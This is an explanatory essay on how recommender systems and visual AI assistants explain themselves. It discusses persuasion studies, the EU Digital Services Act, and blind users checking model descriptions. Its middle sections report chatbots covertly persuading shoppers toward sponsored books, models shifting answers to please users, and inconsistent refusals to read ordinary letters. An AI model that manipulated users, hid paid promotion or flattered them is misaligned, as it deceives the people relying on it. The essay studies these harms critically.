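| Persuasiveness | Get the user to try or buy | "The jacket every hiker wants this autumn" |
| Efficiency | Help the user decide faster | "The cheapest waterproof jacket in your size" |
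| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | A short, friendly description |

No single explanation can serve all of these fully. The remark about short sleeves helps the customer but may lose the sale. A longer list of features would help him decide well but slow him down. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what it reveals. For example, a customer who learns that the system only matched colours may reasonably trust it less.

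An explanation can also be effective without being transparent. In one of Tintarev and Masthoff's examples, "It is a funny comedy" helps someone choose a film even if the system recommended it because similar viewers had liked it.

Sellers can easily count clicks and purchases, which measure persuasiveness. To find out whether an explanation led to a good choice, Bilgic and Mooney proposed a test in 2005 that Tintarev and Masthoff adopted:

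1. The user reads the explanation and rates the item.
2. The user tries the item.
3. The user rates it again.

The result is the first rating minus the second. If a customer gives the jacket 4.5 stars after reading the explanation and 3.5 after wearing it in the rain, the result is 1, so the explanation oversold the jacket by one star. If he gives it 3 stars and then 4, the result is −1, and the explanation undersold it. The ideal is zero, even if he gives the jacket 2 stars both times, because the explanation still gave him an accurate idea of it.

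The differences for the two customers above average to zero, although the explanation misled each of them by a full star. The average absolute difference is 1, which shows how far off the ratings were, while the signed average shows whether the explanations tend to oversell. Tintarev and Masthoff also warn about how the ratings are distributed. If most jackets get 4 stars, a customer who ignores every explanation and always predicts 4 will seldom be far wrong. If an explanation is so vague that some people decline to give a first rating, they are left out of the average and the explanation looks better than it is.

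Tintarev and Masthoff used this test in four studies of films and cameras, comparing explanations that mentioned the features each person cared about with explanations that did not. The researchers were surprised to find that the personalised explanations were worse at helping people judge the items, though people may have liked them more. Participants watched the films in one study, but in some of the others they read online reviews instead of trying the item, which is a weak substitute.

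Tintarev and Masthoff also cite earlier work in which tailored arguments made people more likely to choose a particular house. Personalising an explanation can therefore make it more persuasive but less informative.

### Explanations written to persuade

Language models can write a different explanation for every customer and product at almost no cost. *From latent factors to language* (2025) cites a user study in which people were more willing to act on a recommendation when the explanation drew on their history than when it was generic. That result concerns persuasiveness, as Tintarev and Masthoff define it. Researchers would need a second rating to show whether those people chose well.

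The wording of an explanation alone can change what people choose. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two experiments with 529 people in total, one on instant coffee and one on hotels. A recommender matched products to each person's stated preferences, and a language model explained the matches. Some explanations covered only the preferences. Others added facts about sustainability, which were stated plainly, framed persuasively, or paired with a statement about what other people choose.

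People made sustainable choices 69% of the time when the explanation used framing and 67% of the time when it included the statement about other people. Their choices were about the same with the plain facts as with no mention of sustainability. They still rated explanations with the plain facts more highly than those without them, so ratings would not have shown which explanations changed behaviour.

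People may have overlooked the plain facts until the framing drew attention to them, or they may have considered the facts, found them unimportant and then been swayed by the framing. We can't tell from the experiments which happened. Halimeh and colleagues argue that people kept their freedom, because the explanations changed only what was said about the options, not the options themselves, and satisfaction with the choice did not fall. But a shop could use the same prompts to promote the products with the highest profit margins.

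*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested that kind of selling. The researchers had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a Kindle book to receive. They randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books suited readers no better than the rest. Some participants used a search engine and others a chatbot run by one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

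The last column shows how well people could name the sponsored books afterwards. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
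| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot tried to persuade people, the share who chose a sponsored book was 38.8 percentage points higher than with the search engine. Since 77.6% of search engine users chose an unsponsored book, the chatbot redirected about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen one. The five models did not differ significantly. The labels and warning lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could have been chance.

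Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did could usually identify which books it had promoted. The chatbot could describe a book accurately and still mislead people about why it was recommending it, because it had been instructed to promote that book.

It is less clear whether people ended up with worse books. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers conclude that persuaded people valued their choices as much as the others did. However, participants decided before reading the book, so their decision corresponds to the first rating in Bilgic and Mooney's test, and the study had no equivalent of the second. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points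 in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. So for a small number of people, knowing that the book was sponsored would have changed the decision.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to set out the systems' main parameters in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, along with any options users have to change the parameters. If there are several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily.

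A marketplace could satisfy much of this with a paragraph about past purchases, popularity and price. It would not have to tell a customer why a particular jacket appeared on his screen. Article 26 comes closer to requiring that kind of explanation for advertisements. The platform must label each advertisement, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give meaningful information about why the user is seeing it.

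Both articles exempt most small companies, and they generally don't cover a shop that sells only its own goods. It is less clear how they apply to a chatbot that recommends products in a private conversation.

The book experiment suggests that this kind of disclosure does little to protect shoppers when a chatbot is free to persuade them. When the chatbot labelled sponsored books but used persuasion, 55.5% of people chose one, compared with 26.8% when it described them neutrally, even though they were still listed first. A rule on how chatbots may describe sponsored products would therefore probably protect shoppers better than another label, although it would be harder to enforce.

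The case for such a rule is stronger when the product affects someone's health or savings. Liang and colleagues rank the need for explanation highest in fields such as healthcare and finance, and lower for ordinary shopping and entertainment. One reason is that trying the product may not reveal a mistake. Someone with a cold may give a useless supplement 4.5 stars before taking it, recover as she would have anyway, and give it 4.5 stars again. Bilgic and Mooney's test would score the explanation as perfect because the two ratings match. A travel insurance policy may seem excellent until its owner makes a claim and discovers an exclusion.

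An explanation for these purchases should therefore give facts the buyer can check before she pays, such as the trial evidence for the supplement, the exclusions in the policy and who is paying for the recommendation. "It matches your interest in wellness" may accurately describe the ranking but still be useless to her. Under Article 27, a platform has the same duty for a blood-pressure monitor as for a rain jacket.

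Higher stakes might make shoppers harder to persuade, but there is little evidence for this. Halimeh and colleagues found that wording changed people's choices of both coffee and hotels, even though people usually think harder about choosing a hotel. Salvi and colleagues used free books as the products in their study, and the effect might be smaller for a pension.

### Answers that the user can't compare with the picture

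A blind shopper may need an AI model to identify a product before she can judge it. Apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI describe photos taken with a phone. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the US who used such tools. About 45% said they would mostly or almost always use only AI to read a medicine label, although several of the tools carry warnings against it.

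Privacy is one reason some blind people choose AI over human help. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% leaned towards using only AI, partly to avoid embarrassment, while 53% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. Reading a medicine label involves both privacy and safety, so someone who doesn't want a stranger to know about her prescription may use AI despite a higher risk of error.

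The survey describes errors that could do serious harm. One person's app identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. Another person's app named medicines that were not on the packet. Yet more than half of the respondents rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such errors occur in daily life. In late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using a GPT-4o app that described each photo in one sentence and then answered questions about it. The researchers collected 551 diary entries and compared the app's output with the photos.

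The one-sentence descriptions were very good, and about 92% contained no false information. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The table covers questions that could be answered from the photo.

| Response | All questions (549) | Questions about text or graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incomplete, with nothing false | 63% | 41% |
| Partly or wholly false | 22% | 35% |
| Refused | 11% | 18% |
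| Ignored the question or failed technically | 4% | 6% |

Excluding refusals and failures, 54 of the app's 118 answers about text or graphics (46%) contained something false. The mistakes were often small and hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The app also refused inconsistently. It read out one user's letter in full, including details of his salary, but refused to read a similar letter for someone else.

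Users still rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and only 26 of the 446 completed entries got one of the two lowest ratings. Low ratings typically came from people who could check the answer straight away. One user, for example, was told by the app that a piece of cheese had no mould, but a friend nearby could see some. Ratings like these reflect the errors people notice, so a user who never finds out that the dose was wrong has no reason to lower her rating.

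Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that also gives people less reason to check. One participant gradually stopped checking after a run of accurate answers.

### Bad photos and self-blame

Errors also depend on the quality of the photo. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. GPT-4.1, the best of them, correctly identified 98% of products in clear photos but 75% in photos that were blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed. Its accuracy was 69% when a photo had several flaws. Sighted people could still recognise the products in the flawed photos.

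Blind users often blame themselves for these failures. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people, one of whom summed up the problem as "garbage in, garbage out." Sakib and colleagues call this a self-blame bias and argue that it protects models from criticism. The results for flawed photos suggest that the photo is often partly to blame. But the user can't tell whether the photo or the model caused the failure, and a confident reply to a blurred photo doesn't help her find out.

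An explanation could state what is wrong with the photo and how to fix it. Current apps only partly do this. Seeing AI beeps to help people get a product into view, and Be My AI may suggest taking a new photo. The people Garg and colleagues surveyed were, on average, between slightly and somewhat confident that they knew why a photo was not good enough. Some pointed out that people who have been blind since birth may never have learned how lighting or camera angle affects a picture. An instruction such as "Turn the can slowly to the left" would be more useful to them than "The image is blurry."

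### How blind users look for errors

Explanations that highlight part of an image are useless to someone who can't see it. Sakib and colleagues make this complaint about heat maps and the usual charts of SHAP weights. Written rationales are accessible, but a blind user can't check a sentence such as "The label says 200 mg" against the label, so she needs evidence from another source.

A blind user can sometimes check an AI's description against her own knowledge. *More Than Just Access* (2026) describes a person who caught an error in a measurement because they knew the subject, even though the system's answer didn't indicate any uncertainty. Touch, smell and barcodes can also help. One of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed scans a can's barcode first and then checks whether the AI's description agrees. This is a good test because the barcode doesn't depend on the model's reading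 of the label.

Another user takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. Suppose the model misidentifies the product in a quarter of such photos. If its mistakes are independent, all three answers are right in 42% of cases and all three are wrong in 1.6%, so three matching answers are wrong at most 4% of the time. But if the model is wrong because the label curves around the can, it may repeat the mistake in every photo, and the risk stays close to 25%.

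A second app has the same weakness if it runs on the same model. When two apps give conflicting answers, the user may not know which to believe. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) describes a user who had this problem when one app mentioned a clock and the other a hat.

In an experiment that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants found only about half of an object recogniser's errors, even with repeated attempts. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites another in which participants who believed a recogniser was right were almost as certain about its wrong answers as about its right ones.

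People adjust their trust to the task. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind users generally trusted a model less about where things were than about other matters, and checked its answers more when the stakes were higher. But some newcomers trusted it from the start, and one participant trusted the text it read from packages because they assumed the app would not invent information.

The six people that Sakib and colleagues interviewed strongly preferred a conversation to a fixed description. In a conversation, they could skip irrelevant details and challenge an answer. One said that when they asked whether a shirt was really red, the model apologised and called it maroon. This may have been a correction, but Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues point out that models also tend to give answers that users want to hear. The second answer is weak evidence if the question suggested that the first was wrong.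 Asking "What colour is the shirt?" in a new conversation would be a better check.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

Software can do some of this checking for the user. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a system that prompts three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to describe the same image three times each. Another model breaks the nine descriptions into separate claims, groups those about the same thing and writes two texts. One is a description that includes the alternatives, such as a coffee table with a top of "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)". The other briefly summarizes where the models agree, where they disagree and which details only one of them mentions.

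The percentages are shares of the nine descriptions, not probabilities. In this example, marble appears in all three of GPT-4o's descriptions and two of Gemini's, while glass appears in all of Claude's. The five mentions of marble therefore come from only two models, and repeated answers from the same model add little new evidence.

Fifteen blind people who regularly used AI descriptions tested the system on nine difficult images, including a map, a medicine bottle and a bar chart. For each image, they had up to four minutes to point out claims that seemed false, speculative or matters of opinion. They saw either one description, a plain list of all nine descriptions, or the system's two texts. The second and third rows of the table count only claims that participants flagged as false or speculative.

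| | One description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Rightly flagged as false or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

When people used the system, they flagged 4.9 times as many claims as false or speculative than when they had a single description. Their flags were also more accurate. About 88% were correct with the system, compared with 78% with a single description.

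The figure of 4.9 probably overstates how much better people became at finding errors. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more errors to find. Chen and colleagues did not report what share of the errors people caught in each condition. They also told participants to look for unreliable claims, which someone cooking dinner might not do.

The fall in perceived reliability is hard to interpret for a similar reason. All the images were difficult, so lower trust was probably appropriate. Without easy images, we can't tell whether people would also have lost trust in entirely correct descriptions. Participants did doubt some true claims. One doubted that a map showed Romania because only some of the models' descriptions mentioned it.

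People's reasons for flagging claims show why the system helped. When they saw a single description, they mostly flagged claims because details were missing or the language was tentative, neither of which is a reliable sign of error. One participant thought a chart description was very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was one of the descriptions with the most factual errors. When people saw several descriptions, well over 90% of the claims they flagged were ones on which the descriptions differed.

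Eleven of the 15 participants liked the short summary best. Thirteen found the plain list overwhelming, since a screen reader reads everything aloud in order and the listener has to remember what came before. This is encouraging because *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* cites research on a visual task in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance.

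Agreement between models can still falsely reassure the user if they all misread the same blurred digit. When they disagree about a dose, the user shouldn't follow the majority. If six descriptions give 6 mg and three give 8 mg, the photo or the models can't settle the question, and she should call the pharmacist. Some people in the survey by Garg and colleagues already use ScriptTalk, which identifies medicines with electronic tags instead of photos.

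A single model can also express uncertainty by suggesting a check that the user can make herself. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend nine behaviours for visual assistants, and give the example of a model that reports moderate confidence that some fruit is ripe and suggests checking its softness and smell. The user then has independent evidence and doesn't have to rely on the model's stated confidence. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a study in which blind participants explored images by touch in several layers and became more sceptical of AI errors than they were with captions. The nine recommended behaviours are based on diaries, interviews and earlier research, and still need a trial that counts the errors people catch.

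### When the model also makes the purchase

Both problems occur at once when a blind person has an AI agent shop for her. A sighted customer who sees the wrong item in the basket can stop the purchase. Sakib and colleagues point out that a blind customer has no equivalent way to watch the agent, so an early mistake can carry through to the payment. Taking several photos doesn't help with an agent's decisions, and a sighted volunteer can't undo an order already placed.

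Sakib and colleagues recommend that agents explain each step and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. For a purchase, the agent could read out the exact product name, size, price and seller, taken from the shop's data rather than from a photo. It should disclose whether anyone paid to promote the product. But in the book experiment, most people who received a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book, so the agent should also describe the alternatives in neutral terms.
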